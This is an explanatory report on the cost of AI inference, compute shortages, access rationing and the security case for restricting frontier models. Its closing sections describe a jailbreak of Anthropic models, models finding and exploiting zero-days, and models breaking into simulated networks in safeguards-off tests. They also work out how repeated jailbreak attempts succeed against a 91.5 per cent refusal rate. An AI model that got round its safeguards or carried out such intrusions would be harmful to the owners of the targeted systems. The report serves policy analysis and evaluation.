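Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter as it tried to catch up with demand, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the whole first half, according to the amended filing of 2 November, reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without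 that non-cash charge, the quarter would have ended in profit.

Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, calculates that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times total computing expense, down from 2.08 times in the second. Those ratios imply that computing expense rose about 77 per cent, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 per cent. Computing expense includes research, so the ratios don't give a new margin on serving customers. But its faster growth suggests that an additional token can cost more than the average one when a provider has to rent machines quickly.

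### Why the price per token misleads

A customer who wants a bug fixed or a contract checked cares about the total cost of getting it done. That cost depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes, what share of them the provider charges at the cached rate, and how often the model has to start over.

The 200-step agent described earlier, whose context grows to 423,000 tokens, writes 200,000 tokens and reads about 45 million, nearly all of which it has read before. The writing costs $8, and the reading would cost about $358 at Fable 5.2's full input price. If the provider caches the text between steps, the entire job costs about $21.

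The next table shows the price of the same job on five models. The price of new input includes the fee Anthropic and OpenAI charge to store text in the cache for the shortest period each offers.

| Model | Re-reading cached text | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $17.75 | $4.23 | $8.00 | about $30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.88 | $4.23 | $8.00 | about $21 |
| Kimi K3 | $13.31 | $1.27 | $3.00 | about $18 |
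| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8.88 | $2.12 | $4.00 | about $15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $8.88 | $1.69 | $4.00 | about $15 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same headline prices, but the job costs about $9 more on Astra because OpenAI charges twice as much for cached input. Kimi K3's headline prices are less than half of Fable's, but the job costs only about a sixth less. All five rows assume the same number of steps and tokens, though real models would differ. They also leave out surcharges for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for an earlier version, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, a length this agent would reach well before its last step.

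A change in the cached rate can matter more than a change in the headline price. The job would have cost about $60 on Fable 5 and about $26 on Fable 5.1, although both models had the same list prices of $10 and $50. Anthropic puts the saving on typical workloads at about 25 per cent. This agent saves more than most customers because it re-reads so much.

The $21 bill also allows a rough check on the provider's margin. The hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter rack could do the job for about $2.90, a margin of about 86 per cent. That is close to Anthropic's company-wide figure, but the match is partly luck because the model's size is a guess.

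Reasoning length causes the same trouble. Fable 5.2 has five effort settings that control how much it thinks before answering. CloudZero reports what each cost on the Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests run by the company Artificial Analysis:

| Effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 65 | $26.54 |
| Extra high | 62 | $14.83 |
| High (the default) | 62 | $9.08 |
| Medium | 56 | $3.80 |
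| Low | 54 | $3.10 |

The price per token is the same in every row. At the highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost about twice Fable 5.1's $12.99 per task, even though its tokens were 20 per cent cheaper. Raising Fable 5.2 from the default to the top setting nearly triples the cost per task, adding $17 for three more points. Whether that is worth it depends on the job, and a customer may not know until the task has been run.

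On the same tests, a model with more expensive tokens also beat one with cheaper tokens on both score and cost per task. Opus 5.5 at its highest setting scored 59 at $10.04 per task. Fable 5.2 at its default setting scored 62 at $9.08, though its input and output tokens cost twice as much. These are costs per task attempted, so they don't include any costs that follow a wrong answer.

### Paying for failures

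Rolfes offers a formula that does count it. If a model succeeds with probability p, it needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, and (1 − p) ÷ p of them fail. Then:

cost per finished task = (tokens for one attempt + cost of one failure × (1 − p)) ÷ p

Most of the cost of a failure is the time someone spends noticing the error and restarting the job. Rolfes estimates this cost at $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time. He compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on a job that uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt.

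| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $5 and $25 | $1.25 and $4.25 |
| Tokens for one attempt | $0.60 | $0.13 |
| Assumed chance of success | 90% | 75% |
| Tokens per finished task | $0.67 | $0.17 |
| Cost of failures per finished task | $1.89 | $5.67 |
| Total per finished task | $2.56 | $5.83 |

(The last column is off by a cent because of rounding.) Opus costs nearly five times as much per attempt but less than half as much per finished task, and almost all of the saving is in the employee's time.

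Rolfes assumed the success rates and didn't measure them, and the result depends heavily on them. If Muse Spark succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time, the two models would cost the same. With a 15-point gap in reliability, Opus costs less overall once a failure costs more than about $2.24, and that threshold rises to $7.93 with a 5-point gap. The cheap model may well be the better buy for first drafts or searches inside a company, where someone can throw away a bad result in seconds. The formula also treats each attempt as independent, but a model that misreads a task will often misread it again, so a weak model costs more than the formula suggests.

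OpenAI made a similar case when it launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, arguing that the model needed fewer tokens and retries than its predecessors. OpenAI has an interest in making that argument, but the arithmetic is sound, and customers can test it by recording attempts and corrections.

### Bills for real work

Ordinary jobs cost little. In an example from Anthropic's price list, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for the time the agent spends running. If most of the input comes from the cache, the session costs about 43 cents.

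Models can also do some tasks that few people could. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168. At Rolfes' rate of $17 for ten minutes, that would buy about an hour and forty minutes of an employee's time. The model succeeded in every run it completed, so hardly any of the cost went on failed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had cheaper tokens but never finished the task.

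Anthropic's work on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers, cost far more. In July 2026 the company reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model ran for 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of tokens. Specialists had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, so a government or a large company might consider that a bargain, but the price would stop most academics and nearly every private individual. If Anthropic counted the tokens at list price, the same number of tokens would cost about $32,000 at the November rates for Mythos 5.2. The $100,000 also covers only a successful project, and a buyer hoping for a similar discovery would have to budget for attempts that find nothing.

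### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The highest costs in this range fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini model used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to roughly fivefold over a year.

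Several changes contribute to this decline. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and train models to reason in fewer words. Methods such as speculative decoding let the same machine produce tokens faster, and each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. These gains multiply, so a model that writes half as many tokens at half the cost per token does the job for a quarter of the money.

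Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it. At the faster rate, the price would be $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, someone with $500 to spend would have to wait almost three years.

The FrontierMath comparison is a single example, and it is at the bottom of the estimated range. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in other work, so models with the same test score may differ in quality. A model may also need some minimum size to handle a wide range of long tasks, however well its developer trains it. Epoch AI considers its earlier study of falling prices poor evidence here, because the study left out reasoning models and developers may have tuned models to its benchmarks.

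The argument began as a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that serving costs will be a lasting burden. Ord argues that recent progress comes largely from teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost money with every use. Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often arrive this way, but objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and so missed how cheap the same work became later.

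Anthropic's customers could buy a given result for less in November 2026 than in April, even though the newest model's most capable setting cost twice as much per task as its predecessor. A new ability is expensive at first because the model has to work for a long time to demonstrate it, and because developers can't train a cheaper model to imitate it until the first one exists. The seller also has little reason to charge less while no rival offers the same thing. By the time those conditions change, customers have moved on to harder tasks and a newer model.

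This means that someone who can't afford the best model is delayed rather than excluded. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought that DeepSeek's V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 304 billion parameters, might be the best value, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. But prices can also rise. In June DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the larger V4 Pro at $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output. Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that the company raised its V4 prices steeply in August, though they stayed below those of some main competitors. V4 Pro's cached input cost about a third of a cent per million tokens in June. By late November it cost 2.2 cents even at off-peak hours, about six times as much, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026).

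## How scarce computing capacity rations access

A provider can profit on every answer it sells and still turn customers away because it cannot get more machines when it needs them. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the company's share filing. It therefore based its June 2026 capacity on guesses made in the first half of 2025 or earlier, before its revenue grew 14-fold. The company can rent more at short notice for a higher price, but little was left to rent in spring 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) quotes a cloud company's chief executive as saying that the electric power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for".

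Ordering far more in advance would be risky too. By October, Anthropic had committed to spending about $518 billion on computing over ten years, and it owes roughly 80 per cent of that whether or not customers use the machines, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that he would rather lose some customers for a while than overbuy.

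The shortage is also partly the developer's choice. Most of Anthropic's computing capacity goes to research, training and its own staff's use, and the company does not disclose how it decides the split. Moving machines from research to customers would ease the shortage immediately but slow the start of work on the next model.

### Who gets served first

Raising prices is the simplest way to ration a fixed supply. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20 per cent in 2026, and the price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48 per cent in about two months, according to Ojha in the newsletter *The Compute Crunch*. High prices favour whoever earns the most from each token, so a bank reviewing contracts will outbid a student. They also help to pay for new machines. But Ojha argues that competition for users leads AI developers to avoid open price rises and ration in less visible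 ways, such as usage caps and slower answers.

In March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers' usage allowance, which refills every five hours, run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. It left the weekly allowance unchanged. The company estimated that about 7 per cent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, according to Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*. The rule favoured light users and anyone who could work at other times. The restricted hours ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York, but fell late in the evening and at night in Tokyo.

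In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It announced the deal in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, and on the same day it ended the peak-hour reduction in limits for individual subscribers and doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code, its programming tool. The timing is good evidence that a shortage of chips had caused the limits. OpenAI, which had more capacity, had responded to Anthropic's peak-hour caps by promising to double its own limits, so how much a customer could use also depended on which company they had chosen.

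Customers find usage limits harder to check than prices. In January 2026 some Claude Code users complained that their allowance had shrunk by tens of per cent. Anthropic replied that a holiday bonus had ended, and Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits* noted that missing usage statistics made the dispute hard to settle. Anthropic's terms for the $20 plan let it add caps at its own discretion. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US judge has since allowed customers to pursue claims about Anthropic's advertisement of "5x or 20x more usage" on the Max plan, but dismissed other claims.

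A provider can also keep the largest model for those who pay most and give everyone else a smaller one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets out who gets Fable 5.2, leaving aside temporary launch offers:

| Plan | Use of Fable 5.2 | After the allowance runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | Does not apply |
| Pro ($20 a month) | Only with credits, which the customer buys separately | Does not apply |
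| Max | Up to half of the weekly allowance | Switch to another Claude model or buy credits |
| Ultra | Up to half of a larger weekly allowance | Switch to another Claude model or buy credits |
| API | Any amount within the customer's rate limits, at list price | Does not apply |

Max gives five times the usage of Pro, though Fable uses up the allowance faster than other models. Ultra gives even more, and customers who verify their accounts have no five-hour limit, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

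Anthropic originally planned to take Fable 5 out of every subscription because it was short of capacity. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. From 20 July Anthropic kept Fable 5 in those plans, so competition protected the customers whom rivals most wanted. Anthropic moved subscribers on the $20 Pro plan to credits and gave them a single $100 credit, enough for one of the 200-step agent jobs described earlier, which cost about $60 each on Fable 5.

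Large contracts can also secure priority access to computing capacity. Along with its price rise, CoreWeave sought commitments lasting several years, which a large company can make but a university laboratory with a one-year grant cannot. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that OpenAI was locking up the best chips and might push even Anthropic towards lower-quality ones. The holiday bonus suggests a similar pattern within Anthropic's own service. The company could double subscribers' limits between Christmas and New Year because many business customers were away, which freed capacity they would normally have used.

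### Epoch AI's forecast of a compute crunch

In May 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how far demand would exceed computing capacity. To estimate supply, it assumed that all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, with each user getting at least 35 tokens a second. It calculated the output of one rack, corrected it against measured benchmark runs, and multiplied by the number of racks.

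Epoch AI then estimated demand from the heaviest users it could find. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about one million output tokens per employee per day. Roughly 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

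| Length of prompt (tokens) | Possible output (tokens per second) | Compared with the engineers' demand |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5 to 100 times as much |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.5 to 30 times as much |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Between an eighth and 2.5 times as much |

The chips could comfortably handle short requests, but demand from long agent sessions might already have exceeded their capacity. Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had both been growing about tenfold a year. If supply and demand kept growing at these rates, the ratio of supply to demand would shrink by a factor of about three each year. A fivefold surplus would vanish in about a year and a half, and a hundredfold surplus in a little over four years.

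Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of computing capacity was probably near, especially for agents working with long contexts. It expects frontier models to become more expensive and to be used mainly for work that justifies the price, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller models. It expects small models to improve quickly enough to match today's frontier models before long, so it does not think those users will end up with worse AI than they have now.

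Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing today's tokens are, or whether small ones account for most of the growth. Price changes affected demand during the period, and the analysis leaves out efficiency improvements, which let smaller models replace larger ones but also create new uses. The supply figure covers only about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which makes it too low, but it also assumes that every chip is used to serve users, which makes it too high, since Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on other things.

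The demand estimate may be too high as well. By October, companies of all kinds were watching their AI spending and limiting what engineers could use, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145 per cent to about 45 per cent, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Token use can grow faster than revenue when prices fall, so the slowdown weakens the estimate but doesn't refute it.

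Early evidence supports the predicted split between users. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheaper open-weight models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic, whose models are more expensive, still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Developers may not behave like the public, though.

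The leading developers can still get more machines by outbidding other users of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and that share grew by a third each year, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI thinks the two companies probably caused most of the 30 per cent rise in the price of renting chips in early 2026. They can therefore ease the shortage for their own users partly by making it worse for everyone else. Once they have most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as factories and power stations allow.

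### Ord's argument about computation per answer

Even much more computing capacity would not serve everyone if each answer took far more computation. Ord (2025) observes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers can improve results by training a larger model or by letting a model compute for longer on each question. He cites reports that training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought modest gains, and research suggesting that ten times more computation per answer helps about as much as three to ten times more training. If gains from training run short, developers will rely more on longer computation.

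His next premise is that a developer pays for training once but pays for longer computation with every answer. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he compares training to an employee's schooling and the computation to the hours the employee spends on a task. An employer who wants better work from longer hours has to pay for those hours every time.

When a model is ready, Ord writes, its developer can use the chips that trained it to run many copies at once, perhaps millions by Amodei's estimate. If each copy needs 100 times the computation, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies and do 1 per cent as many tasks, so the model's first effect on the world is smaller. A system that would have done a person's work for a dollar an hour might cost $10,000 an hour, which few employers would pay. How fast it spread would depend on how fast its price fell. Ord sees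 an advantage in this delay, because researchers could study the system, and politicians could see it demonstrated, before it changed the economy.

When everyone used much the same model, rich customers could not buy better answers than anyone else. Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), cites Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money could buy a better Coke than the one a poor man drinks. Once longer computation improves answers, customers can pay for better ones, and OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that computed longest.

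The same essay gives a formula for the total computation a model uses over its life. Leaving out the later stages of training, it is:

total computation ≈ parameters × training tokens + questions × parameters × tokens per answer

For a model with a trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens and writing 1,000 tokens per answer, answering questions overtakes training in total computing after ten billion questions. A billion people asking one question a day would reach that point in ten days, or in under two and a half hours if each answer took 100 times as many tokens. For a single question, however, the developer could generate trillions of tokens before the computing used came near that of training. A laboratory can therefore use far more computing on each of a few problems than it could ever offer the public per question.

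### One fleet at two levels of effort

Suppose a provider has 1,000 of the racks described earlier, each running the hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model at 20,000 tokens a second. Each user asks 20 questions a day and gets 1,000 tokens in reply to each, or 20,000 tokens a day in all. That is one second of a rack's time, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

users = racks × 86,400 ÷ rack-seconds per user per day

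| How people use the fleet | Users it can serve |
|---|---|
| Everyone at ordinary effort | 86.4 million |
| One user in a hundred at 100 times the effort, the rest at ordinary effort | 43.4 million, of whom 434,000 get the higher effort |
| Everyone at 100 times the effort | 864,000 |

In the second row, one per cent of users take up half the machines. The last figure is somewhat optimistic, because a 100,000-token answer adds to the stored context that the rack must fetch at each step. This cuts the rack's output by roughly 28 per cent and the number of users to about 620,000. Each answer would take about 47 minutes, compared with about 21 seconds at ordinary effort. These figures all hold only if users spread their questions evenly over day and night, so a real fleet would serve fewer people.

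An ordinary user costs this provider 8 cents a day and pays 80 cents at Fable 5.2's output price. A user at 100 times the effort costs $8 to $11 a day and pays $80. Both are profitable, but if everyone chose the higher effort, the provider would have to turn away 99 of every 100 users for lack of computing capacity.

### Computation inside the laboratory

Ord's conclusions change if the developer uses the extra computation before release. The developer can let a model work for a long time on many problems, keep the best answers, and train a new model to reach them quickly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, using a long search to choose its moves, and then trained its network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days it scored about 5,185 on the Elo scale used to rate players, when the best humans were in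 the low 3,000s. Without search, the trained network still scored 3,055, roughly the level of a professional.

If language models can follow the same path, the public may get a capable model that is cheap to run, because the developer has already done the long computation. Ord is unsure whether they can, because the gains may level off quickly or appear only in subjects where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. He also warns that outsiders would know less about a developer's best model while it was still in the laboratory.

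The record since 2025 suggests that both things happened. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's newer model matched an older one's score with about an eighth of the tokens, as one would expect if developers had trained long reasoning into shorter answers. Anthropic spent far more of its computing budget inside the company than on its customers. Prices for using models have also fallen. OpenAI cut one of its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic reduced the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September and said that the cost per task had fallen by about 40 per cent. Morningstar, an investment-research firm, estimates that the price of processing text has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. If that is an average over all models, part of the drop reflects customers moving to smaller ones.

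The prediction that new models would have a small impact at first has held up less well. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter came from models less than six months old, so customers took up new models quickly despite the limits. Ord wrote that prices would keep falling, and his argument concerns only the time before they do. But that time was short for most work, and the provider could rent chips beyond those that had trained the last model.

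Access has become unequal in the way he expected. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but cost more than eight times as much. A Pro subscriber's monthly fee would not cover one task at the highest setting. The difference in quality is modest on these tests, and most users would rarely notice it in a short answer. It matters more in work where a model can keep trying until a result passes a check, as in the $100,000 search for a weakness in HAWK.

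## The security case for restricting access

High prices and scarce chips can limit access to a model without anyone intending it, but a developer or government that forbids access has to give a reason. In 2026 that reason was usually national security. Some people who call a frontier model a national security asset treat it as a hazard, like a stock of nerve agent, because anyone who uses it may do serious harm. Others treat it as an advantage, like a broken enemy code, because a state gains by having it while its rivals do not.

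A frontier model can be both, but the two ideas call for different limits:

| Question | Model as hazard | Model as advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Who should go without it? | Anyone likely to misuse it, at home or abroad | Rival states, and anyone who might pass it to them |
| Should a foreign bank's security team have it? | Yes, after vetting | Only if the bank's country is a reliable ally |
| Does a limit by nationality help? | Little, since it admits criminals at home | Yes, if the provider can enforce it |
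| What should happen to a flaw the model finds in common software? | The finder reports it so that everyone can fix it | The state may prefer to keep it for spying |
| When can the limit end? | When the safeguards hold or defenders have fixed the worst flaws | When rivals have caught up |

The same policy can therefore serve one aim and defeat the other. A citizens-only rule leaves flaws in American computers too, because it denies the model to programmers around the world who maintain software that Americans use. A developer that gives foreign banks access to its model and reports every flaw it finds makes the world safer from hackers, but gives up much of what a spy agency would value in the model.

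In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly found the jailbreak in the two models, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The order applied only to foreigners, although a jailbreak is dangerous in anyone's hands. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, quoted a security researcher who thought the order had backfired because it took the models away from defenders.

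### Help for attackers: software

The hazard argument holds only if the model gives attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere, its safeguards sometimes fail, and a delay gives defenders time they can use. If attackers gain little, restricting access prevents little harm. If the safeguards hold, the developer can sell the model with its dangerous abilities blocked. If defenders cannot use the time, a delay only postpones the harm.

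The strongest evidence that models help attackers comes from software security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test at Anthropic. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. It could find and exploit zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser.

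One of the flaws had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that searched OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Two other results bear more directly on misuse. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. The older Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write attacks. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also made the model better at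 repairing code, so a developer cannot easily build a strong programming model that lacks it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. In a separate search of open-source software, outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were in fact high or critical.

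In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic kept the details to itself, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues also published cryptographic fingerprints of their findings, so that outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic had them at the time. But Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of disclosures for about three months after publishing it.

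The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides evidence from outside the company. Finding a flaw is only one of the many steps a break-in usually takes. In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

In December AISI reported on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into at a median cost of $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company doing sensitive research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the Windows systems in the research area. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Mathur's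 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens.

The conditions of the test affect how much it reveals about real attacks:

| Condition | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their safeguards off | Easier than for an ordinary customer |
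| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier than against a company with a good security team |
| A router error let the models reach internal systems from the start | Easier, because they did not have to break in from outside |
| A Windows feature that protects passwords was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier than against a company that keeps up to date |
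| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear, since careless users and old systems often help attackers |
| The models worked alone | Harder than for a skilled attacker who guides the model |

AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, both warn about most of these points. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.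 A team that monitors alarms day and night would have had 15 hours to notice the attack, but many companies have no such team.

Tests on real software and hardware also found limits. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a success rate of 39 per cent on the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

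So far, criminals have mostly used AI for familiar kinds of attack. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC's annual review covered 337 incidents and found no case in which AI had enabled a new class of attack. Clarke's *Claude Mythos a "warning shot" about AI risks, says top cybersecurity chief* reports that Richard Horne, the agency's head, had argued in April that AI was not yet a national security threat because models like Mythos were only exposing more weaknesses. But the hazard argument doesn't depend on new kinds of attack. An old method does more damage if an attacker can use it against a thousand companies at once, and the NCSC expects AI to make existing attacks faster and more widespread. The incident record also comes from a period when most criminals could not use the strongest models without safeguards, so it is weak evidence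 of what would happen if they could.

### Help for attackers: biology

The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, the other danger people most often cite. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best mid-2025 models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

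Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. In an analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty still included no effect. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

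AI helped far more in a study of computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. These results need not conflict with the laboratory trial, because a novice in a laboratory also has to keep cells alive and handle equipment, and written answers help less with those tasks.

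A model can carry out a computer attack from beginning to end, but a person still has to do the physical work of making a virus. A biologist who already has the practical skills might therefore gain more from a model than a novice would, but the trial did not test skilled people. It also used models more than a year behind the best of late 2026. The trial is good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 made novices dangerous, but it is weak evidence about current models.

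### Safeguards and a head start

A model that could help attackers might still be safe to sell if it reliably refused to do so. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards in testing, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. About one attempt in twelve still worked. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance.

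This calculation exaggerates the risk of long attacks, because a 15-hour break-in gives the provider many chances to notice what the model is doing and close the account. The calculation is more accurate for a single dangerous fact, which an attacker needs to get only once. In Zhang's study, almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

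Developers' judgements of their safeguards can change quickly. On 22 May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm from models like Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public. The reported jailbreak that led to the June order came within days. Anthropic said it exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, which covers models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's rules require extra safeguards before it releases such a model, and it later sold Astra to the public. Both companies thus treated the danger as a reason to improve their safeguards before release rather than to withhold the model from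 the public permanently.

Delaying a model's general release might help where safeguards fall short. Anthropic argues that a restricted release can give defenders a lasting advantage. Carlini and colleagues compare models with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now routinely use them to find flaws in software before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues expect models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run too, but attackers could have the upper hand at first if companies release models carelessly.

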